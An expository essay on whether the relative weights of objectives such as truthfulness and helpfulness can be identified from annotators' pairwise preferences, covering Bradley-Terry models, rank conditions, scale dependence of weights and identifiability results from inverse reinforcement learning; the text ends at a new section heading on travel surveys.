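# Can the weights of competing objectives be identified from which response annotators preferred?

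## What it means to recover weights from choices

Preference data for language models usually comes from annotators who read a prompt and two responses to it, then mark the better one. Developers gather thousands of these marks, use them to train a reward model (a second model that gives any response a single score), and then adjust the language model until its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, that single score has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface they worked in. Economists and decision analysts have studied for longer whether choices alone can show how much each quality counted, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

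An annotator compares two responses to a question about mixing two medicines. Response A is factually correct but gives the user little to act on. Response B is practical and well organised but misstates a dose. On scales from 0 to 4, A scores one point higher on truthfulness and one point lower on helpfulness. The annotator picks A. In this comparison, one point of truthfulness outweighed one point of helpfulness, but a single choice doesn't show by how much.

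Whether the weights can be identified matters when a developer wants to apply the same trade-off in a new setting. It may never matter to a developer who only wants to predict choices on pairs much like those already seen. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) blend the parameters of specialist models, one per quality, into a single model for a particular user. The blend needs a coefficient for every quality, and there are 29 qualities for summarising radiology reports. Users may find it easier to compare two summaries than to supply 29 numbers, so Shen and colleagues infer the numbers from comparisons.

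Recovered weights could also be used for auditing. Lambert describes the link from a company's written specification, through the labels, to the finished model's behaviour as largely unaudited. With the weights, someone could check whether annotators whose instructions ranked truthfulness first did put it first. The weights also matter because training pushes a language model toward responses that score well, and so toward responses unlike the ones annotators compared. Two sets of weights that predict the same preference for every pair in a dataset can rank these new responses very differently.

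### The linear Bradley-Terry model

An attribute is a quality on which two responses can differ, such as truthfulness or length. It becomes an objective when someone wants a system to pursue it. A weight is how much one unit of an attribute adds to the overall value of a response. Write x for the list of differences within a pair (A's scores minus B's) and w for the list of weights. With two attributes, A's value exceeds B's by

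w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Any value that two responses share has no effect on which one an annotator prefers. Adding ten points of value to every response to a prompt would change no choices, so comparisons determine scores only up to a constant, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*

The ratio of two weights, or trade-off ratio, is how much of one attribute makes up for the loss of one unit of another. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls this a value trade-off.

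Adding up weighted differences requires strong assumptions. The step from 0 to 1 on truthfulness must be worth as much as the step from 3 to 4. The rate of exchange between truthfulness and helpfulness must also stay the same regardless of the responses' other qualities, a condition decision analysts call mutual preferential independence. An annotator who forgives a factual slip in a harmless response but never in a dangerous one violates this condition. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a manual for British civil servants, treats the answer "it depends" as a warning sign when people are asked to trade one criterion against another.

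People are also inconsistent, so the model needs noise. The Bradley-Terry model makes the probability of preferring A a logistic function of the difference in value:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x)).

When w·x = 0, the annotator is equally likely to pick either response. The probability of picking A rises to 73% at w·x = 1, 88% at 2, and 95% at 3.

Suppose the annotator judges many pairs like the medicine pair, with x = (1, −1), and picks A 73% of the time. The logistic function equals 73% at 1, so w₁ − w₂ = 1. In many other pairs, A is one point more truthful but two points less helpful, so x = (1, −2). The annotator picks A exactly half the time in these pairs, so w₁ − 2w₂ = 0. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives w₂ = 1, so w₁ = 2. For this annotator, a point of truthfulness is worth two points of helpfulness.

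A less consistent annotator judges the same pairs and picks A 62% of the time in the first and 50% in the second. The logistic function reaches 62% at about 0.5, so the same algebra gives w = (1, 0.5). Both weights have halved, and their ratio is still 2. We can't tell from the choices whether this annotator cares half as much about both qualities or cares just as much and chooses more erratically. We can write the log-odds as s(w·x), where the noise scale s measures how consistently choices follow the difference in value. (Despite the name, a large noise scale means little noise.) We can recover only the product of the weights and the noise scale, because weights of (2, 1) with s = 0.5 produce the same percentages as weights of (1, 0.5) with s = 1.

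Shen and colleagues write the same model with a temperature, τ = 1/s, and point out that multiplying the weights and the temperature by any common factor leaves every probability unchanged. They therefore require non-negative weights that sum to one. Both annotators above then have weights (2/3, 1/3), with temperatures of 1/3 and 2/3. This is a sensible reporting convention, since the choices fix the ratio of the weights. Anyone who compares raw weights between two groups of people is also comparing noise scales.

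A single choice shows which option someone prefers but not how strongly, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) stress in *ResponseRank*. Someone who takes apples over oranges and bananas over grapes has not revealed which preference is stronger. In the Bradley-Terry model, strength is estimated from how often each option is chosen, and these frequencies are informative only because people do not always choose the same way. Suppose an annotator with no noise always picks A at (1, −1) and always picks B at (1, −3). Those choices establish that w₁ is greater than w₂ and less than 3w₂, so the trade-off ratio w₁/w₂ lies between 1 and 3. Repeating the same two kinds of pair would not narrow that range.

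### Identification and estimation

We could treat the percentages in the example as exact because the annotator judged "a great many" pairs. With 100 judgments of each kind, two standard errors come to about ten percentage points, so we could easily observe 40% or 60% when the true figure is 50%. If we put those figures into the same equations and keep the other percentage at 73%, the trade-off ratio ranges from 1.7 to 2.7. With 10,000 judgments of each kind, it ranges only from 1.96 to 2.04, so this is an estimation problem that more data can solve.

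Identification concerns what would remain unknown even with unlimited data. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) credits Tjalling Koopmans with first formalising this idea, in 1949. Koopmans supposed that the researcher already knows the full probability distribution of the observations, and asked which parameters that knowledge would determine. For annotators, this means assuming that we know the exact win rate for every kind of pair in the dataset, then checking whether more than one set of weights fits those rates.

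Often more than one does. Suppose every pair in the dataset has x = (1, −1). A million judgments would put the win rate at 73% with great precision, and w₁ − w₂ at 1 with great precision, and would do nothing else. All of these weights fit perfectly:

| Weights (truthfulness, helpfulness) | Trade-off ratio | A's win rate at (1, −1) | A's win rate at (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0.1) | 11 | 73% | 71% |
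| (2, 1) | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| (5, 4) | 1.25 | 73% | 5% |

Three developers who each adopted a different row would predict the annotator's choices equally well until the language model began to produce responses that were two points less helpful but one point more truthful than the alternative. They would then disagree about nearly all of those comparisons.

If both weights are positive, however, w₁ − w₂ = 1 implies a ratio above 1, so the annotator must care more about a point of truthfulness than about a point of helpfulness. Economists would call the ratio partially identified, because the data and assumptions confine it to a set that is smaller than the full range of possibilities but larger than a single point. Manski observes that for most of the twentieth century researchers treated identification as all or nothing, and made whatever assumptions would produce a single number. If we assumed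 here that helpfulness has a weight of exactly 1, the ratio would be exactly 2. But the conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions become stronger, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

Shen and colleagues derive the condition under which choices determine a single weight vector. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so two weight vectors w and w′ produce the same probabilities exactly when (w − w′)·x = 0 for every difference x in the data. If the observed differences span the space of weights, meaning that no direction in that space is perpendicular to all of them, then w = w′ is the only solution. This is the rank condition. The differences (1, −1) and (1, −2) satisfy it for two attributes because neither is a multiple of the other. Differences such as (1, −1), (2, −2) and (3, −3) fail it however many are collected, because they are all multiples of one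 another. A dataset in which helpfulness never differs within a pair also fails. If truthfulness and helpfulness always rise and fall together by the same amount, as in (1, 1) and (2, 2), the choices determine only the sum of the two weights.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes a related requirement for models that give each item its own score instead of building the score from attributes. The comparisons must link all the items into one connected network. Kaufmann and colleagues give an example for language models. If annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data provide no basis for comparing the value of a poem with that of a program.

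The rank condition depends on how many independent directions the comparisons cover, and more comparisons need not add new ones. Shen and colleagues prove a bound on this number. With 29 qualities and weights that sum to one, there are 28 free directions, and ten comparisons can inform at most ten of them. Their method is Bayesian, so a prior (a distribution over weights chosen before any feedback arrives) supplies the rest. In simulations that drew the true weights from that same prior, their nominal 90% intervals for the temperature-scaled weights contained the true values 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons. Intervals computed from the prior alone had similar coverage and width, so the ten comparisons had contributed little.

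Weights fitted to choices can still be useful. After 100 choices by each simulated persona (a language model playing a user with particular tastes), the personas preferred the Bayesian blend for summarising radiology reports to an equal-weight blend in 91.7% of decided comparisons. Yet a plain maximum-likelihood fit beat the Bayesian blend in about 72% of decided comparisons on that task, even though its coefficients varied more from one sample of feedback to the next. A persona can prefer a blend whose coefficients aren't that persona's weights. A preferred blend is enough for a developer who only wants better summaries, but an auditor also needs to know whether its coefficients match the persona's weights.

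The rank condition guarantees that the answer is unique, but not that it is true. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when choices don't follow a Bradley-Terry model, fitting one anyway converges on the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, where closeness is averaged over pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data. The approximation can therefore change with the mix of pairs, even if the annotators and their tastes stay the same.

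### A weight needs a unit

The weights (2, 1) in the earlier example depend on the scales used to score the responses. If truthfulness is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 while helpfulness stays on 0 to 4, one point of truthfulness on the old scale becomes 0.25 on the new one. The pairs with differences (1, −1) and (1, −2) now have differences (0.25, −1) and (0.25, −2), and the weights that reproduce 73% and 50% are (8, 1). The trade-off ratio has risen from 2 to 8, although nothing about the annotator has changed. It is correct to say that truthfulness matters twice as much as helpfulness to this person on the old scales, and eight times as much on the new ones, but neither ratio is meaningful unless the scales are specified.

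Putting every attribute on a common scale doesn't remove the problem. Shen and colleagues divide each reward by its standard deviation, so each weight is the value of one standard deviation and depends on which responses are in the sample. They then divide each pair's differences by the largest of them. This keeps the numbers in a convenient range but changes what the weights measure, because (1, −1) and (2, −2) become the same observation. In the plain model, those two pairs have win rates of 73% and 88%.

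Decision analysts encountered this problem decades ago when they asked people for weights directly. The Government Analysis Function warns against basing weights on a criterion's name and perceived importance. Safety, for example, can seem to deserve a very high weight even when the worst option is almost as safe as the best. Its manual recommends swing weighting, in which people rank and rate the swings from the worst to the best level on each criterion. A swing weight is the per-unit weight multiplied by the range between those levels.

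*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives an example in which a mismatch between weights and scales changes which car wins. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, with 0.1 each for fuel economy, performance and style, and compares three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If each attribute is scaled so that the worst car gets 0 and the best gets 10, a practice Monat associates with Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 work among others, the cheapest car wins with 7.0 points, against about 4.1 for the middle one. It wins because it saves the buyer $200 or less, and it is no better than its rivals on anything else. This scaling is valid only if the weights shrink along with the ranges. When they do, the weight on price drops from 0.7 to about 0.18, and the most expensive car wins.

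People don't shrink an attribute's weight enough when its range narrows. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found smaller adjustments than the theory requires with both methods they tested. They also devised an index of the adjustment, where 0 means none and 1 means the full amount. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking for weights. By Monat's account, direct ratings of importance scored 0.12 on the index, swing weights 0.62, and explicit trade-off judgments between 0.63 and 0.78. People came closer to the full adjustment the more a question forced them to weigh one attribute against another.

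There is a decent argument for learning weights from choices, because choosing between two responses forces annotators to weigh the objectives against each other, and the weights account for the different units. But this doesn't settle what "importance" should mean when reporting the results. Suppose truthfulness has a weight of 2 per point and responses in the dataset differ on it by at most half a point, while helpfulness has a weight of 1 per point and responses differ on it by up to four points. The largest possible effect is then 1 for truthfulness and 4 for helpfulness. Helpfulness will determine most of the choices, even though a point of truthfulness is worth twice as much.

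### Conflict pairs and dominance pairs

In a dominance pair, one response is at least as good as the other on every attribute and better on at least one. Any set of positive weights picks the same winner, so the winner is no evidence for one set over another. In a conflict pair, each response is better on at least one attribute, so choosing between them involves a trade-off.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of conflict among four pass-or-fail criteria for answering the question "How can I get to campus?" One response names two ways of travelling and mentions the cost. The other selects a single option and stays within twelve words. If the two criteria that the first response passes have weights of 0.35 each and the other two have weights of 0.15 each, the first response wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and swapping the weights makes it lose by the same margin.

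Taken literally, the Bradley-Terry model can also recover weights from dominance pairs. With w = (2, 1), a response that is one point more truthful and otherwise equal wins 88% of the time, and one that is one point more helpful and otherwise equal wins 73% of the time. The weights can be calculated from those two percentages. But this calculation assumes that the logistic curve has exactly the right shape and that the annotator is equally careful with both kinds of pair. If errors of truthfulness are simply easier to spot, the gap between 88% and 73% reflects that difference in difficulty rather than a difference in weight. The conflict pair at (1, −2), which A wins half the time, requires much weaker assumptions. Under any noise that treats the two responses alike, a 50% win rate means that one point of truthfulness balances two of helpfulness.

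Partially identified weights are enough to decide some conflict pairs. If we know only that w₁ exceeds w₂ and both are positive, the more truthful response has the higher value at (2, −1), but either response could have the higher value at (1, −2). Pan and colleagues use this idea in an evaluation rule that declares a winner only when the same response wins under every admissible set of weights.

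How often objectives conflict depends on the attributes and on who writes the responses. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that on two standard datasets, separate reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness ranked only 26% of response pairs in the same order. For humour and helpfulness, the figure was 36% on one dataset and 38% on the other. Conflict between these objectives was therefore the norm in this data, though the rankings come from reward models scoring the output of a single fine-tuned model and are a rough guide to what human annotators see.

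Even with many conflict pairs, the estimated weights can be misleading. A dominant attribute may decide nearly every choice a person makes, leaving little evidence of the weights on the others. A ceiling effect, where nearly all responses are at the top of an attribute's scale, can make that attribute look unimportant only because the responses barely differ on it. Annotators may also follow a heuristic, a rule of thumb that ignores some of the information. In that case, values, attention and default habits can explain the same choices equally well, as *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows for limited attention.

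## What the theorems on reward learning allow

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer a reward function from behaviour, so its theorems bear directly on what we can learn from an annotator's choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward function, which assigns a number to every step an agent can take. An algorithm then searches for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that collects the most reward over time. IRL starts from the policy and works back to the reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer of an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of its cost function, which are weights on competing costs. An annotator's choice between two responses is about the smallest case the theory covers, since it has one situation and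 two actions, and the episode ends after the choice.

Ng and Russell (2000) first set out the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and noted that a large set of reward functions fits the same optimal behaviour. The most extreme example is a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal (The Gradient, *Learning from humans*). Ng and Russell proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from other policies. This gives a usable reward, but the analyst's rule selects it from a set that the behaviour alone cannot narrow down.

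Weights of (0, 0) likewise explain every choice of a noiseless annotator, because they make every pair a tie and either choice is consistent with a tie. The Bradley-Terry model excludes them, because with zero weights it predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, and a 73% win rate for even one kind of pair contradicts that. Identification therefore depends partly on an assumption about noise.

### Changes of reward that leave the data the same

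*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which rewards remain possible given unlimited data of each common kind. It treats a data source as a function that takes a reward and returns data, and lists the transformations of the true reward that leave the data unchanged.

An assistant can either answer a vague request directly or ask a clarifying question first. For one user, the question is worth −1, the better answer that follows is worth 4, and a direct answer is worth 0.5. Rewards one step later count half as much (a discount factor γ of 0.5), so asking and then answering has a total value of −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. If the question were instead worth 0 and the answer after it 2, the total would still be 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the direct answer would still be worth 0.5. Comparisons between complete conversations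 therefore can't distinguish a user who dislikes clarifying questions from one who doesn't mind them.

This change is an instance of potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here Φ is 2 in the state just after the question and 0 elsewhere. For single responses, shaping subtracts the same constant from the reward of every response to a given prompt, which is the harmless shift that comparisons never reveal. In longer conversations, it can change the weight on a behaviour from −1 to 0.

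Demonstrations also don't reveal whether reward has been moved among the possible outcomes of one action while keeping its average the same, a change Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. Suppose a model can guess at a hard question or abstain, that abstaining is worth 2, and that guesses are right half the time. One demonstrator values a right guess at 4 and a wrong one at −2, for an average of 1. Another values any guess at 1. Both abstain, and if both choose noisily, they guess equally often. Asking them to compare a right guess with a wrong one would distinguish them, because only the first prefers the right guess.

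| Data, in unlimited amounts | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Changes to steps that can never happen |
| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state; changes to steps that no episode reaches |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Changes to impossible steps; multiplying all rewards by a positive constant; in some environments, any order-preserving change that keeps zero at zero |
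| Noiseless comparisons of complete episodes | At least everything that noisy comparisons of complete episodes miss, and multiplying all rewards by a positive constant |
| Demonstrations by a noisily optimal person | Any shaping; S′-redistribution |
| Demonstrations by an optimal person | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

Noisy comparisons narrow down the possible rewards more than noiseless ones do, because the frequency of mistakes shows how large the gap in value is. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and would not hold for many other kinds. Their theorems also assume that the noise scale is known. If it is unknown, as it is for annotators, noisy comparisons can't detect whether all rewards have been multiplied by a positive constant either.

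Choices between gambles can also reveal the size of the gaps. Someone who prefers response B to a 50/50 gamble between A and C values B above the midpoint of the other two. This inference doesn't require noisy choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that a full set of such preferences over complete episodes determines the reward up to scaling, equal-start shaping and the rewards of unreachable steps.

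Some of these ambiguities disappear when value is a weighted sum, because a weight vector has far fewer free parameters than an arbitrary reward function. An order-preserving change can turn rewards of 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 2 and 300, but the new rewards will usually not be a weighted sum of the same attributes. If the linear form is right, it excludes many rewards that the choices alone would permit.

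### When ambiguity is harmless, and when it isn't

Skalse and colleagues treat undetected changes to the reward as a problem for an application only if rewards that fit the same data lead to different decisions. In a fixed environment, most of the data sources in the table are good enough for computing an optimal policy. Noiseless comparisons are an exception, because they only rank outcomes, which is not enough to choose between risky actions.

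In the example of guessing and abstaining, the two explanations recommend the same action at the model's current accuracy, so a developer who only wants the model to act well could adopt either. They disagree if a better model guesses right 90% of the time. Under the values 4 and −2, a guess is then worth 3.4 on average, more than the 2 for abstaining. Under the flat value of 1 for a guess, abstaining is still better. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the data cannot detect S′-redistribution and an action's chances of leading to each outcome have changed, then for any average value you choose, some reward fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment. The proof requires that the reward be allowed to depend on the outcome as well as the action.

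The weights on truthfulness and helpfulness have the same weakness. All weights with w₁ − w₂ = 1 lead to the same decision as long as the two responses in every choice differ by (1, −1). Once training produces responses that differ in other ways, the three candidates compared earlier, with ratios of 11, 2 and 1.25, can lead to different decisions.

Economists know this point as the Lucas critique, and Cao and colleagues cite it as a reason for wanting the actual reward rather than one that merely reproduces current behaviour. An auditor has to report the weights themselves, so two candidate sets of weights with different ratios are different findings even if both reproduce current behaviour.

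### Watching the same reward in several environments

If a changed environment exposes the ambiguity, observing behaviour in more than one environment might remove it. Cao and colleagues show how much there is to remove. They study a person who chooses noisily but otherwise optimally, with the amount of noise λ known. Take the observed policy π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s, and pick any function v that assigns a long-run value to each state. Exactly one reward then produces both the policy and those values:

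r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where T(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ and the sum runs over all next states. Since v is arbitrary, each state contributes one free number. With ten states and three actions the reward has 30 entries, the policy supplies 20 independent facts, and 10 numbers remain free.

A second person with the same rewards and a different discount factor can resolve this ambiguity. In the clarifying-question example, let q be the value of the question and a the value of the answer after it, and fix the value of the direct answer at 0.5. A person with γ = 0.5 chooses as if the longer route were worth 1, so q + 0.5a = 1. A more patient person with γ = 0.9 chooses as if it were worth 2.6, so q + 0.9a = 2.6. Subtracting gives a = 4, so q = −1. The alternative values q = 0 and a = 2 no longer fit, because they would make the longer route worth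 only 1.8 to the patient person.

Cao and colleagues prove that two different discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how to test whether two environments differ enough. They stack the environments' transition probabilities and discount factors into one matrix. With n states, the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank condition for weights plays the same role, with a new kind of conflict pair in place of a new environment.

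Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the reward if the environment contains an exogenous variable, which is one that evolves independently of the agent's actions and everything else, such as the weather or stock-market movements. They suggest restricting the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features, and identification becomes easier with fewer features. If no combination of the features is constant across all states and actions, the analyst can recover even the reward's additive constant. All this assumes that the experts share one reward function and that the analyst supplies the features.

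In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) name the two sources of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability covers shifts and rescalings of the reward, which they consider superficial. Experimental unidentifiability comes from having seen too few environments. A learner free to choose any environment can remove this second kind quickly, because the number of environments needed to learn a reward on d states to accuracy ε grows only with log(d/ε).

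### Summed reward or regret

Each of these results depends on a rule linking rewards to choices. The usual rule for comparisons is that people prefer the segment of behaviour with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge a segment by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available decisions. An optimal step has zero regret, even if it turns out badly.

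In one example, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky action gives either a win reward or −10 with equal probability. If the win reward is 11, the risky action averages 0.5 and is optimal, but if it is 9, the average falls to −0.5 and the safe action is optimal. Noiseless annotators who judge by summed reward prefer a win to safety and safety to a loss in both cases, so their choices can't show which action is optimal. Annotators who judge by regret prefer both risky segments to the safe one when the win reward is 11, and prefer the safe segment to both risky ones when it is 9.

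Logistic noise would make the weights in the summed-reward model identifiable here, but only in principle. With a noise scale of 1, an annotator would wrongly prefer safety to a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the reward for winning is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9. A dataset of ordinary size would contain too few such mistakes to distinguish the two rewards.

Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based preferences over all pairs of segments of a given length determine the set of optimal policies, with or without noise. Preferences based on summed reward can fail to determine this set, even with noise. In a task that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so the best policy becomes avoiding the goal forever. Segments of equal length gain the same amount, so preferences between them don't change. Skalse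 and colleagues get a more favourable result for noisy comparisons of fragments because they allow the fragments to differ in length and include an empty one.

If a language model's two complete responses answer the same prompt and the episode then ends, the best attainable value is the same for both and cancels, so regret and summed reward predict identical choices. Their predictions differ when annotators judge one turn in the middle of a conversation. The clarifying question has an immediate reward of −1, against 0.5 for answering directly, so summed reward predicts that the annotator will usually reject it. But the question has lower regret, because it leads to a total reward of 1. If annotators chose the question, an analyst who assumed summed reward would infer that they like being questioned.

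Knox and colleagues also tested the two models on people. They taught subjects the payoffs of a delivery game on a grid and asked them to compare short segments of driving, which after filtering gave 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences better, and the reward functions learned with it tended to produce better driving. This is decent evidence that summed reward is the wrong default for partial episodes, but it comes from one deterministic game whose rewards the experimenters had explained. The regret model also requires annotators who can recognise a good decision, and people reading an unfamiliar legal argument may not be able to.

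### What a person wants and how the person errs

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the case where we know nothing about the rule linking rewards to behaviour. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

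Any reward function fits the observed policy π if it is paired with a planner that outputs π regardless of the reward. The ambiguity doesn't depend on such an odd planner. If a planner p and reward R fit, then so do −R and a planner that negates its reward before applying p. For example, an annotator who wants truthful answers and picks them makes the same choices as one who wants false answers and always picks the answer they want less.

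In the logistic model, the same reversal is the identity s(w·x) = (−s)(−w·x). Requiring the noise scale s to be positive rules out the reversal. This requirement is so natural that few people would notice making it, but it assumes something about the annotator's competence that no set of choices could establish.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation isn't the simplest, where simplicity means the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few instructions, so the opposite explanation is about as simple as the true one. Degenerate explanations, such as "wants nothing and just does π", are close to the shortest possible, while a realistic account of human bias needs a long program. These conclusions apply to "reasonable" programming languages, a notion that nobody has defined precisely, because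 someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. More environments don't necessarily resolve the ambiguity either, and Armstrong and Mindermann contrast it with Amin and Singh's on this point.

I think the milder cases are the ones that matter for weights, and they are harder to dismiss than the idea that annotators choose the response they like least, which nobody seriously believes. Suppose an annotator gives truthfulness a weight of 2 per point but perceives only half of every difference in truthfulness, because they miss many errors. Their choices will match those of someone who sees every error and gives truthfulness a weight of 1. Unlike a change in the noise scale, partial blindness to one attribute changes the ratio of the weights, so an audit would yield a ratio half as large as the one the annotator would endorse.

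Extra information can distinguish the two people. The analyst could point out the factual errors and see whether the choices change, but the inference would still assume that this improved the annotator's perception without changing the weights. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They argue that people must already share many of them, since people often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally.

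In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) regard some error in the assumed rule as unavoidable, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. They also report experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model led to smaller ones. This gives some reason to keep improving models of annotators, even though no dataset can prove that a model is right.

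### When only the shape of the noise is unknown

In a case between a known logistic curve and a completely unknown planner, annotators tend to choose the response with the higher weighted value, but nobody knows how their error rate falls as the gap between the two values widens. The trade-off ratios can still be identified under some conditions.

The maximum score method, which Manski introduced in 1975, makes a weak assumption, that A wins more than half the time exactly when w·x is positive. It then looks for the weights w that make the sign of w·x agree with as many choices as possible. Multiplying w by a positive number never changes that sign, so the method can recover at most the direction of w, which gives the trade-off ratios. It recovers the direction fully only if the data contain pairs arbitrarily close to the point of indifference.

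Scores on a coarse scale only narrow the ratio of the weights to a range. Suppose the true weights are 1.8 and 1, and both attributes are scored in whole points from 0 to 4. Response A wins more than half the time when it scores 2 points higher on the first attribute and 3 lower on the second, so the ratio exceeds 1.5. It wins less than half the time when it scores 1 point higher on the first and 2 lower on the second, so the ratio is below 2. No other available pair narrows this range. A logistic model would give a ratio of exactly 1.8 from the same win rates, but the extra precision comes from the curve it assumes between weighted score differences and win rates.

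A slightly stronger assumption is that the win rate rises strictly with w·x, along the same unknown curve for every pair. We can then compare win rates between pairs. A wins more often at (2, −4) than at (−2, 3), so 2w₁ − 4w₂ exceeds −2w₁ + 3w₂, and the ratio w₁/w₂ exceeds 1.75. Like the logistic model, this assumption would fail if annotators could spot errors of truthfulness more easily than failures of helpfulness.

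Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, applies this idea to language models. The paper assumes a single-index model, in which the win rate is an unknown increasing function of the difference between the two responses' values. Even if that function can take any increasing shape, comparisons among three responses to a prompt determine the values up to a positive scale and a constant for each prompt. This is because the difference between responses 1 and 3 must equal the difference between 1 and 2 plus the difference between 2 and 3. So if a function m converts one set of differences into another that fits equally well, it must satisfy m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v), and the only increasing functions that do are straight lines through zero. The proof requires that all three comparisons can occur in the data and that the differences take a rich enough range of values.

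In simulations with 1,000 preference pairs, Kallus compared methods built on this model with direct preference optimisation, a standard training method that assumes the logistic curve. All of them did well when the curve was logistic. As it moved further from logistic, the standard method's results got worse, and one of the new methods stayed ahead throughout. But Kallus aims to find a good policy, and explicitly does so without identifying the parameters behind it. A developer could get the overall ranking of responses right this way and still have no separate weights for truthfulness and helpfulness.

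### Objectives learned from the same choices

In the cases so far, someone had already scored the responses for truthfulness and helpfulness, so only the weights had to be estimated from the choices. The weights are arbitrary if the objectives are learned from overall preferences too, by training a network to output several numbers per response, treating those numbers as the objectives, and fitting a weight for each at the same time.

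Let A be any invertible matrix. Replace the attribute differences x by Ax, and the weights w by A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. Then

(A⁻ᵀw)·(Ax) = wᵀA⁻¹Ax = w·x.

The value of every pair is unchanged, and so is every choice probability, whatever the noise law. Here are four descriptions of the annotator with weights (2, 1):

| Objectives | Weights | Difference in value at (1, −1) | Difference in value at (1, −2) |
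|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness; helpfulness | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Twice truthfulness; helpfulness | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Truthfulness plus helpfulness; helpfulness | (2, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| Twice truthfulness plus helpfulness; helpfulness | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

This person gives helpfulness half the weight of the other objective, equal weight, negative weight or none, depending on the description. More comparisons can't distinguish the four descriptions, because they all make the same prediction for every possible pair. Adding annotators doesn't help by itself either, because the same matrix converts everyone's weights from one description to another. For example, weights of (1, 2) in the first description become (1, 1) in the third. Requiring non-negative weights excludes only the third description.

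This gives a quick test for claims about recovering several objectives from preferences. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, set out to infer latent, vector-valued rewards from noisy comparisons and to establish when the underlying objectives are identifiable. By their theorem, if the differences in vector return between trajectories span the whole space, logistic regression on those differences recovers the weights to accuracy ε, with a number of comparisons proportional to d/ε² for d objectives. But an analyst can run that regression only if the differences are already known, so the theorem adds a sample size to the rank condition and covers only the weights on given objectives.

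If the objectives are latent, the guarantee fails. Multiplying every vector return by A leaves differences that still span the space, so the theorem's assumption holds for both the original and the transformed objectives. Both produce identical data, yet their weights, (2, 1) and (2, −1), point in directions 53 degrees apart. No estimator can be close to both weight vectors, however many comparisons it has. Cherukuri and Lala list trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness in language models among the applications, but their guarantee would apply there only after someone had measured helpfulness and harmlessness.

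Rolland and colleagues' result on weighted features passes the test because the features are inputs to it. So does the method of Shen and colleagues, which starts from a separate reward model for each quality. A developer who wants to learn the objectives as well could ask annotators which response is more truthful and which is more helpful, alongside which is better overall. Each learned output then has to reproduce its own set of labels, so mixtures such as "truthfulness plus helpfulness" no longer fit. A can then only rescale each attribute separately, which leaves only the choice of units open. Units are easier to choose for length, since anyone can count it in words.

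## Travel surveys: respondents who always choose the fastest or the cheapest

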